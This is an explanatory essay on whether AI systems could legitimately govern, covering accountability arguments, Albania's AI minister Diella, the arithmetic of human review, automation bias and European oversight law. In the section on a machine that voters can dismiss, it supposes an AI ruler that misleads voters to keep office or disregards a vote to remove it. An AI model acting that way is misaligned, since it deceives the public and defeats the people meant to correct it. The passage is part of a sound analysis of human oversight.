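For decisions such as granting bail or removing a child from its parents, Engin and colleagues require a person who is present in the act of deciding. So they would rule out fully automated systems and also those with a human "on the loop", who only watches from a distance or reviews the results afterwards.

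Weizenbaum thought computers lacked the wisdom to decide how society is organised. Engin and colleagues leave open whether people or machines decide better, and base their argument on the difference between answerability and accountability. Engineers can make a system answerable by recording its outputs and letting auditors inspect its logic, but accountability also requires someone to bear responsibility and face sanctions. There must also be an unbroken chain of authorisation, which in a parliamentary system runs from the civil servant to the minister, then to parliament and the voters. Engin and colleagues hold that authorisation is by its nature a relationship between humans, so the chain cannot end in an algorithm.

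Engin and colleagues also describe an "accountability-capability paradox". As a system improves, officials come under more pressure to delegate to it and become less able to question it. Suppose a program is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and an official who studies the same files is right in 950. When the two disagree, the official is nearly always wrong, and soon learns to sign whatever the program recommends. The official still formally makes the decision, but in practice the program determines it. Better technology makes this worse, so Engin and colleagues think only the design of institutions can prevent it. They cite Robodebt as a case in which human review gradually disappeared.

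Engin and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people write the rules an algorithm follows, so its decisions are really theirs. The reply is that decisions belong in the core because nobody can write adequate rules for them beforehand. When an algorithm applies a principle to a situation its writers never imagined, those writers have not decided the result.

Another objection is that a second AI could oversee the first. The reply is that this makes the chain of oversight longer and more complicated, but it still does not end in a person.

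The strongest objection, in their view, is that a good algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these are real gains. But the gains improve what the system does without making anyone new responsible for it.

The reply about rules applies best to the fourth kind of decision, because an irreversible decision can still follow from a rule that people settled in advance. The American formula for allocating donated kidneys can determine who lives without any official judging the patients case by case, yet the officials who adopted it seem fully accountable for it. Unless that system is illegitimate, which few people believe, irreversible consequences are not enough to put a decision in the core. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the boundary lies in particular fields.

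They also allow machines to make some decisions whose combined effect is large. Removing one post from a social network rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can change what a country can discuss. No one could take part in every removal, so for such cases they ask instead for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it.

Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position on different grounds. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Oversight is a looser requirement than taking part in the decision itself, and a person who supervises the system and can intervene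 might satisfy it.

### The responsibility gap

The claim that somebody must answer for a decision assumes that somebody can fairly be held responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this assumption. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they understand and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it causes harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

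Suppose a benefits program learns from its cases that people who frequently move house tend to make false claims, and stops their payments. The programmers wrote no rule about moving house. The officials who run the program tested it carefully and found nothing wrong. A family that has just fled a violent relative loses its income, and everyone involved can truthfully say they did not intend or foresee it.

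Daniel Tigard denies that this leaves a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The officials in the example could not foresee the particular error, but they knew that a learning program might make errors and chose to use it on people whom an error could seriously harm, so they can answer for that choice. Peter Königs (2022) asks why a gap would be so bad, since accidents that are nobody's fault also harm people.

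The law can assign liability without settling the philosophical dispute, as Britain's rules for self-driving cars do. Sætra suggests similar arrangements for an AI government, in which the producers could be legally liable for its decisions or a human council could take charge of controlling it.

Producer liability would work better for cars than for governments, because an insurer can compensate an injured cyclist but no company could compensate a whole country for a recession. It may also be impossible to tell whether the machine's policy caused the recession. A council could at least resign, but it would be accountable for the machine's policies only if it had the power and knowledge to stop them, and in that case people would still be governing.

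### A machine that voters can dismiss

Engin and colleagues say that accountability needs an agent whom others can sanction or remove. Machines can also be removed. For example, a constitution could let a machine govern for four years, after which citizens would vote to keep it or replace it with a rival from another developer. The machine would publish its reasons for every decision, and a court could switch it off sooner if it broke the law.

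This arrangement would do much of what elections do now. Voters could remove a machine that governed badly, and its successor could reverse its policies. A dismissed machine could not stage a coup with allies in the army, though its developer might try to.

Punishment is harder. Politicians respond to the threat of losing office because they want to keep it. If a machine does not care about staying in office, that threat cannot improve its behaviour, and voters have to rely on choosing a good one. If its developers make it care, they give it a reason to mislead voters. Human politicians have that reason too, but a more competent machine may be better at misleading them.

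It is also unclear whether a machine can take responsibility in the way victims want. A family whose benefit was wrongly stopped may want somebody to admit wronging them and to feel bound to make amends. A machine can produce the words of an apology and reverse the decision, but whether it can mean the apology depends on disputed questions about machine minds. Appointing a machine to office, as Albania did with its AI minister, does not settle those questions.

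Whether accountability needs a human therefore depends partly on how it is defined. A machine can be accountable in the sense that it can be removed, though perhaps only people can be accountable in the sense of bearing guilt. Many voters care more about removing bad rulers than about whether those rulers feel guilty.

For citizens to be able to dismiss the machine, people independent of it must count the votes and control its off switch, and a replacement must be ready to take over the next day. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that the framers of the US Constitution relied on officials who disagree with one another to resist concentrated power. A single system that ran the courts, the police and the election office would have no such officials, so a vote to dismiss it would take effect only if the system complied.

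If those people exist and can act, the machine is like an independent central bank, which makes important decisions under a mandate that a legislature can change. Citizens could reasonably regard it as legitimate, but it would not have fully replaced human rulers, because people would still decide who governs.

### A perfectly reliable and transparent machine

Some of these objections would disappear if the machine always achieved its objective, never made a factual mistake, and could show anyone exactly why it decided as it did.

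| Argument | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| Brennan's competence principle | It would no longer count against the machine, if the machine's objective is morally reasonable |
| Danaher on comprehension | No, if citizens can follow the explanations |
| Danaher on participation | Yes, because understanding a decision is different from taking part in it |
| Innerarity on what machines can know | No, because such a machine would prove him wrong |
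| König and Wenzelburger on learning | Yes, where people have yet to decide what they want |
| Estlund on authority | Yes, where reasonable people dispute the objective |
| The non-delegable core | Yes, because it does not depend on the quality of decisions |
| The responsibility gap | Mostly no, because unforeseen errors would not occur |

Estlund's objection would be weaker than it is today, because after decades without an error few reasonable people would doubt the machine's forecasts. They might accept its authority over flood defences or interest rates. Perfect transparency would not have the same effect on disputes about values, because a libertarian could see exactly how much weight the machine gave to equality and object to that weight.

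No evidence that a machine makes better decisions could affect the argument for a non-delegable core, which is a reason to be cautious about that argument. It has to be weighed against the harm that worse decisions do. If human judges wrongly jailed 1,000 people a year and the machine would wrongly jail none, the 1,000 could fairly ask why having a person to blame was worth their freedom. Engin and colleagues themselves say that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. They do not say how large the improvement would have to be to outweigh the need for a human decision-maker, and their principle implies that no improvement could.

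Citizens might answer Estlund's question by choosing the machine themselves. If a large majority voted for its rule after a free debate, its supporters could say the voters had made it boss. The minority would have much the same complaint as the losers of any election, provided they could try to win a later vote. If the decision were permanent, people not yet born would have a stronger complaint. Engin and colleagues argue that a decision that prevents later generations from changing course is not fully legitimate, because those generations never authorised it.

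A vote could therefore give a machine wide powers for a limited term more easily than it could give it permanent power. At the end of the term, the machine could advise citizens on whether to renew its mandate, and by assumption its advice would be accurate. It could not make that decision for them, because its right to govern during the next term would then rest only on its own judgement that it governs best.

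## What political power have AI systems been given so far?

No national government has handed its powers to a machine, even temporarily. Albania went furthest in name. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, which is how a state buys things such as roads and medicines. By late November 2026 there was no evidence that Diella had chosen the winner of any state contract, although its title suggests that it does so.

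### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians obtain documents through the government's website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it and gave it the appearance of a woman in traditional dress. Rama said the new minister would be immune to bribes and threats, and would make tenders for public contracts "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, described the job as assessing every bid independently.

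The law gave Diella much less power. Albania's constitution allows only adult citizens to become ministers. In Article 3 of the decree appointing Prime Minister Rama, the president made him directly responsible for Diella, so he is formally accountable for what it does. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, noted that the government had repeatedly promised human supervision, with elected officials formally making the decisions.

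People and organisations, rather than the AI minister itself, are answering for its avatar in court. The actor Anila Bisha alleges that the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, which it denies. According to the German broadcaster DW, she is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company involved in producing the avatar.

A program may have real influence even when officials keep formal control. EUISS warned that Diella would make countless "micro-decisions" about how to sort and present information. Suppose 20 companies bid for a contract and the program puts three at the top of the list. An official who reads only those three has legally made the decision, but the program has eliminated the other 17.

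Diella had not started the job, so that risk lay in the future. Brojka (2026) called the announcement "border-line PR" in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the campaign group European Movement Albania. Brojka also understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that AI would come into use in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. An undated government statement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of the following year.

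On 17 November Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. According to the official text of his speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would open a company's records in more than 40 public registers with one click and oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. But Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin* reported that Rama also said losing bidders could check the process by hand and humans would still make the decisions. He announced a second avatar, Gjon, to share the work.

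In the same speech, Rama said that the share of procurement procedures without competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. If those figures are right, Albania achieved that reduction without AI choosing any winning bidders.

### The investigation into AKSHI

Tirana Times (2025) reported that Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI in December 2025, and that the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the authorities had ordered more than €40 million in assets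 seized. The contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders.

By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but not indicted them, and the accusations remain unproven. The former director was still under investigation on 3 November, though the High Court had replaced house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

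Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Nobody can bribe an AI minister in the ordinary sense, but one that scored every bid honestly would not have protected the entrepreneur. Corrupt officials can also write a specification that only one company can meet, and that company would then win even if the AI scored the bids fairly.

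### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

A few candidates have asked voters to put an AI system in charge of a city. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, with a robot's face on his posters. He proposed using AI to analyse the city's budget and residents' requests. He came last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes, or 9 per cent. If he had won, Matsuda would legally have been the mayor and made the final decisions.

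Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising that a chatbot called VIC, built on OpenAI's technology, would make the mayor's decisions and that he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI system cannot hold office, and OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller stayed on the ballot and received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the primary.

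Miller's promise would not have bound him, so he could have ignored VIC once in office. But if he had won and kept his word, VIC, though it held no office, would have had more power than Diella has ever had.

### Laws and rules drafted by machines

AI systems have had more effect on the text of laws than on the choice of who governs. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a bill to stop charging residents for stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues could have rejected the text, though they did not know where it came from.

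In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan to use AI to help write new laws, suggest changes to existing ones and track their effects. Officials expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. The cabinet and the country's rulers still approve federal laws, but the only national assembly is advisory, so human control over lawmaking there does not amount to control by voters.

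In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told staff that the rules only had to be good enough, not perfect. Officials still have to approve each rule, the law normally requires them to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and a court can strike down the final rule.

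In all three places, people enacted proposals that the machine had drafted. The machine's power depends on how much of each draft people change.

### What the law says about delegation

Some countries already have laws on when a machine may decide alone. Since 2017, German law has allowed computers to issue administrative decisions without human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. A program could be allowed to calculate a standard fee under this rule, but not to make a decision that requires weighing a family's hardship.

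An Australian case shows what can happen without a clear rule. Software at the tax office produced a letter that appeared to release a man named Pintarich from interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, but in 2018 the Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The ruling protected the principle that people make the decisions, but it meant Pintarich could not hold the tax office to the letter he had relied on.

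Legislatures had to learn how to delegate long before computers. Caputo notes that an agency may come to pursue goals of its own once Congress has given it power, as an AI system might. His reading of American administrative law suggests five tests for handing a decision to a machine:

- The delegation has a limited purpose and an "intelligible principle" to guide it.
- On questions of major importance, the legislature has delegated the power explicitly.
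- The decision-maker gives its true reasons and follows a process that others can review.
- The people affected can take part before the rules are final.
- Where the stakes require it, an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. It concerns using AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a company must test a new model, so applying it to procurement extends it. The first test, the "intelligible principle", is also weaker than it sounds. The US Supreme Court introduced the phrase in 1928, when it let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, and 1935 is the only year in which it has struck down laws for delegating too loosely to the executive.

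### Could a program award a contract?

Suppose a town wants a new school. One company offers to build it for €10 million in 24 months, and another for €10.9 million in 18 months. The faster bid costs €900,000 more and saves six months, so it is better if each month saved is worth more than €150,000. If the council publishes how much it values each month saved before the bids arrive, a program can pick the winner and give the true reason in one line, and a losing company can check the arithmetic.

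This award could pass all five tests if a law authorised it, the public could comment on the scoring formula and a named official answered for the result. It would be much harder to justify if the council also asked for "good design" and left the program to define it. The program would then be making the value judgement, and the losing company would have no published standard to appeal to. A contract that committed the town's budget for decades would probably count as a major question, which needs a more explicit mandate.

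Albania's arrangements do not yet meet these tests for awarding contracts automatically. In 2024 it amended its procurement law to allow the use of AI in drafting calls for bids, supporting digital auctions and purchasing, suspending and resuming tenders after complaints, and monitoring contracts.

| Test | Position in Albania |
|---|---|
| Limited purpose and guiding principle | The law lists four tasks but describes them in general terms |
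| Explicit mandate | None of the four tasks is awarding contracts |
| Reasons and review | Rama has promised that bidders can check the process by hand |
| Public participation | Brojka found no published assessment of the need or public benefit |
| Accountable person | Rama is responsible for Diella, but the amendments name no institution liable for faults in a procurement system |

Automatic suspension comes closest to the power to make decisions. Officials could reverse a mistaken suspension, though the delay might cost a company money. Brojka also warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour companies that won them through corruption, which would make the old favouritism seem neutral.

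### What the public would accept

For a 2021 report, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, which newspapers often report as half of Europeans wanting to replace politicians with AI. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed.

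That question combined two proposals, so people who just wanted fewer politicians could say so only by accepting the AI as well. Two years earlier, the university had asked about letting AI make important decisions about running the country, and only a quarter of Europeans were in favour. The results may differ mainly because of the wording.

More recent surveys cover specific public tasks. In a 2024 IE University survey of about 3,000 Europeans, 79 per cent approved of using AI to improve services such as traffic, but 64 per cent opposed using it in parole decisions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults in the United States whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in a list of activities. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but about 60 per cent wanted it to have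 no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Even the favourable answers do not show support for full replacement, because "a role" could mean giving advice.

In an older experiment that tested replacement directly, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had 572 people judge European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the shared arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate. The shared arrangement is close to what Rama now describes for Albania, where a program would prepare the decision and an official would make it.

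## Does a human in the loop make decisions better?

In the most common compromise between human and machine government, a program recommends a decision and an official approves or rejects it. People expect the official to catch the program's errors, take account of facts missing from its data, show mercy where a rule would be too harsh, and bear responsibility for the result. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. A caseworker who cannot tell a sound fraud score from a faulty one may still know that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital.

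### The arithmetic of overriding

A machine might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and get 900 right. If a reviewer then overrides 100 of its answers, of which 30 were wrong and 70 were right, the reviewer corrects 30 errors but introduces 70. The number of right answers falls from 900 to 860.

With yes-or-no questions, every override either fixes an error or creates one, so review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides fix errors. The reviewer in this example has some skill, because 100 cases picked at random would have included only about ten errors and the reviewer found about 30. That was still fewer than half of the overrides, because the machine's correct answers outnumbered its errors by nine to one.

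Better machines are harder to review. Let a be the share of answers the machine gets right, h the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrides. Review raises accuracy when:

h × (1 − a) > f × a

If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer in the example is only about four times as likely, overriding 30 per cent of errors and about 8 per cent of correct answers.

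This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. But the machine's errors might leave families without food, while the reviewer's mistakes might only let a few people keep a small payment. The 30 corrections would outweigh the 70 new mistakes if each correction counted for more than about 2.3 times as much as each new mistake, and choosing that weight is a value judgement.

### Experiments with people and AI

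*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper extracted 370 results from them and put these on a common scale of standard deviations.

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For decisions between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. For creative tasks such as writing, the combination did 0.19 better than the person or AI alone, whichever was better, though that could have been due to chance.

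The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
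| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If so, human review adds the most accuracy where people are better at the task than the machine, which is also where a government has the least reason to use the machine.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a review of experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and AI agents keep it up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that the review contained 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. That shortfall is based on only 171 results, because most of the studies didn't test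 the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

*AutoAnalysis* does not separate the models of 2025 and 2026 from earlier ones. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. Newer models are more capable, which should make it harder for a reviewer to improve on their answers. In Posner and Saran's experiment on choosing between state laws, for example, all of GPT-5's answers were legally correct, so a judge who reviewed them could not have improved on them.

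AI advice would therefore probably improve decisions in an office that relies on people alone, but an office with a machine that already outperforms its staff would probably lose accuracy by giving them the final say. Dividing the work may be better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because those studies may have differed in other ways too.

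### Automation bias

Some human reviewers reject good advice from machines because they distrust them. Others accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. This bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to know which advice is wrong and what people would have answered without it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, participants identified aircraft in ten scenarios, five easy and five hard. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong and compared participants' answers before and after they received it.

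*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. In the key test, the AI gave wrong advice on identification tasks that were easy enough for participants to have a good chance of noticing the error. Cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public 18.2 per cent. People's experience with AI and their scores in the practice round made no clear difference.

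Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants on a fictional staffing decision in which a prediction conflicted with other evidence. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. People may therefore tend to defer to advice in general, rather than to algorithms in particular. However, the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually wary of algorithms.

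The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that neither training nor explicit instructions to check the machine's work eliminate the bias.

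Having AI explain its answers is a popular remedy, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2026 review, AI that explained its answers improved people's performance more than AI that did not. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Both findings can be true, because if explanations lead people to follow the AI more often, their average score rises when the AI is usually right, even if they become worse at noticing its errors.

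A more promising method is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, but this takes time that automation was supposed to save. An office that makes 20,000 decisions a week would need about 270 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each one, but only nine to spend a minute.

### Missing facts and mercy

A reviewer with relevant information that an algorithm lacks is much better able to improve on its decisions than one who sees only the same file. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, the few judges who outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it seemed to make more use of such information.

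Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some families, and researchers later found that the staff had overridden many of the wrong scores. The staff probably benefited from knowing what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account.

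If the missing fact is common, such as a hospital stay, an office can add it to the form and let the program use it. Human review is most useful for facts so unusual that nobody thought to ask about them.

Counting errors cannot test mercy, because an official who shows mercy departs from the rule on purpose. But officials who can be lenient can usually also be harsh. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often jailed defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

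A legislature could allow reviewers to soften the machine's decisions but not to make them harsher. A reviewer could then waive a debt for someone who is dying, but could not add a penalty because a claimant was rude. Reviewers could still reserve their mercy for people like themselves, so the office would have to check who received it.

### Moral crumple zones

Finally, people expect a reviewer to take responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

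One of her examples is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

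Uber had put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it combined the jobs, which let it run more cars. The remaining employee had to watch a machine that usually worked, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned that people do badly. By checking videos, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, but the investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked Vasquez's videos.

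Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that she could probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force if she had been watching the road. They gave her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision as contributing factors. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

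Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone.

Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, so she was partly at fault. The case still fits Elish's idea because only she received a criminal penalty, although managers had disabled one safeguard, removed another and given her a job that people are known to do badly.

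Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks operators are more likely to be blamed for a system's failure when the accident attracts publicity before anyone has established the cause, and when the operator seems to have been able to intervene.

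Public officials can end up in the same position. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the three companies that produced the system blamed the officers too. According to Green, the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but other people had chosen to give them an unreliable tool.

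Engin and colleagues want a person to take part in every decision in their non-delegable core, but they reject the assumption that someone's formal presence is enough for accountability. An official can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if they have the time, information and authority to decide differently.

### What European law requires

European law gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest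 the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 appears to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's data protection regulator says that a decision is still covered if the employee approves it without meaningfully reviewing it, and European guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether an official thought about a case before signing.

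In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule harder to avoid. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow could count as an automated decision even if an official signs the letter. The court did not specify how much influence is enough.

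The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

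These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope gives the date for AI built into products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028.

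### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches are flawed because most evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these rules call for, and because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected.

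Green's clearest example is a 2016 judgment by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS risk score. The court accepted that such scores might be unreliable, but allowed judges to use them with discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and it must then be reliable enough for that purpose.

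Oversight rules also let an agency defend a system in contradictory ways. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers by calling it objective and precise. When critics objected, it said the algorithm only gave staff a second opinion.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is reliable. If it planned to rely on human review, it would also need experiments showing that people could do this review, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval.

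His proposal does not require a person in every decision. He accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement in them could make the results worse. He proposes that people decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

The main risk of his approach is delay. While an agency gathers evidence about a new system, its staff keep making decisions that nobody has tested to the same standard. If the existing process is as inconsistent as the Miami asylum decisions, waiting also harms people. An agency could reduce this risk by testing its current decisions and the proposed system at the same time.

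### Alternatives to approving every case

People can concentrate on the decisions where they are most useful instead of approving every one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose matching oversight to the task, with stricter control over actions that nobody can undo and less where the result is easy to check. In uncertain conditions, they would call in a person when a problem arises instead of at fixed checkpoints. They also stress that one person can reliably supervise only a limited number of AI agents.

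Human review works better when it follows an appeal, because the people affected help to find the errors. Suppose the machine again gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and 100 people appeal, 50 of them with good reason. As before, the reviewer overrides 30 per cent of the errors and about 8 per cent of the correct answers.

| | Reviewing every case | Reviewing appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
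| Errors among them | 100 | 50 |
| Errors fixed | 30 | 15 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 70 | 4 |
| Right answers afterwards | 860 | 911 |

This reviewer raises accuracy whenever more than about 21 per cent of the decisions they review are wrong. A machine could achieve the same thing by referring the cases where its confidence is lowest, provided its confidence is lower when it is wrong. The reviewer would also have ten times as long for each appeal.

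Appeals miss errors in a person's favour, since hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. They also miss people who do not know they can appeal, cannot prove their case or, like many claimants in Michigan, never see the notice. An appeal may also succeed only after the person has lost their home. An office could reduce the harm by continuing to pay the benefit until the appeal is decided.

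Audits can find faults without anyone complaining. Staff take a random sample of decisions and reinvestigate each one, using evidence the program did not have. If a fault affects 5 per cent of decisions, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one example. A fault that affects 1 per cent is harder to find, and a sample of 30 would miss it about three times in four.

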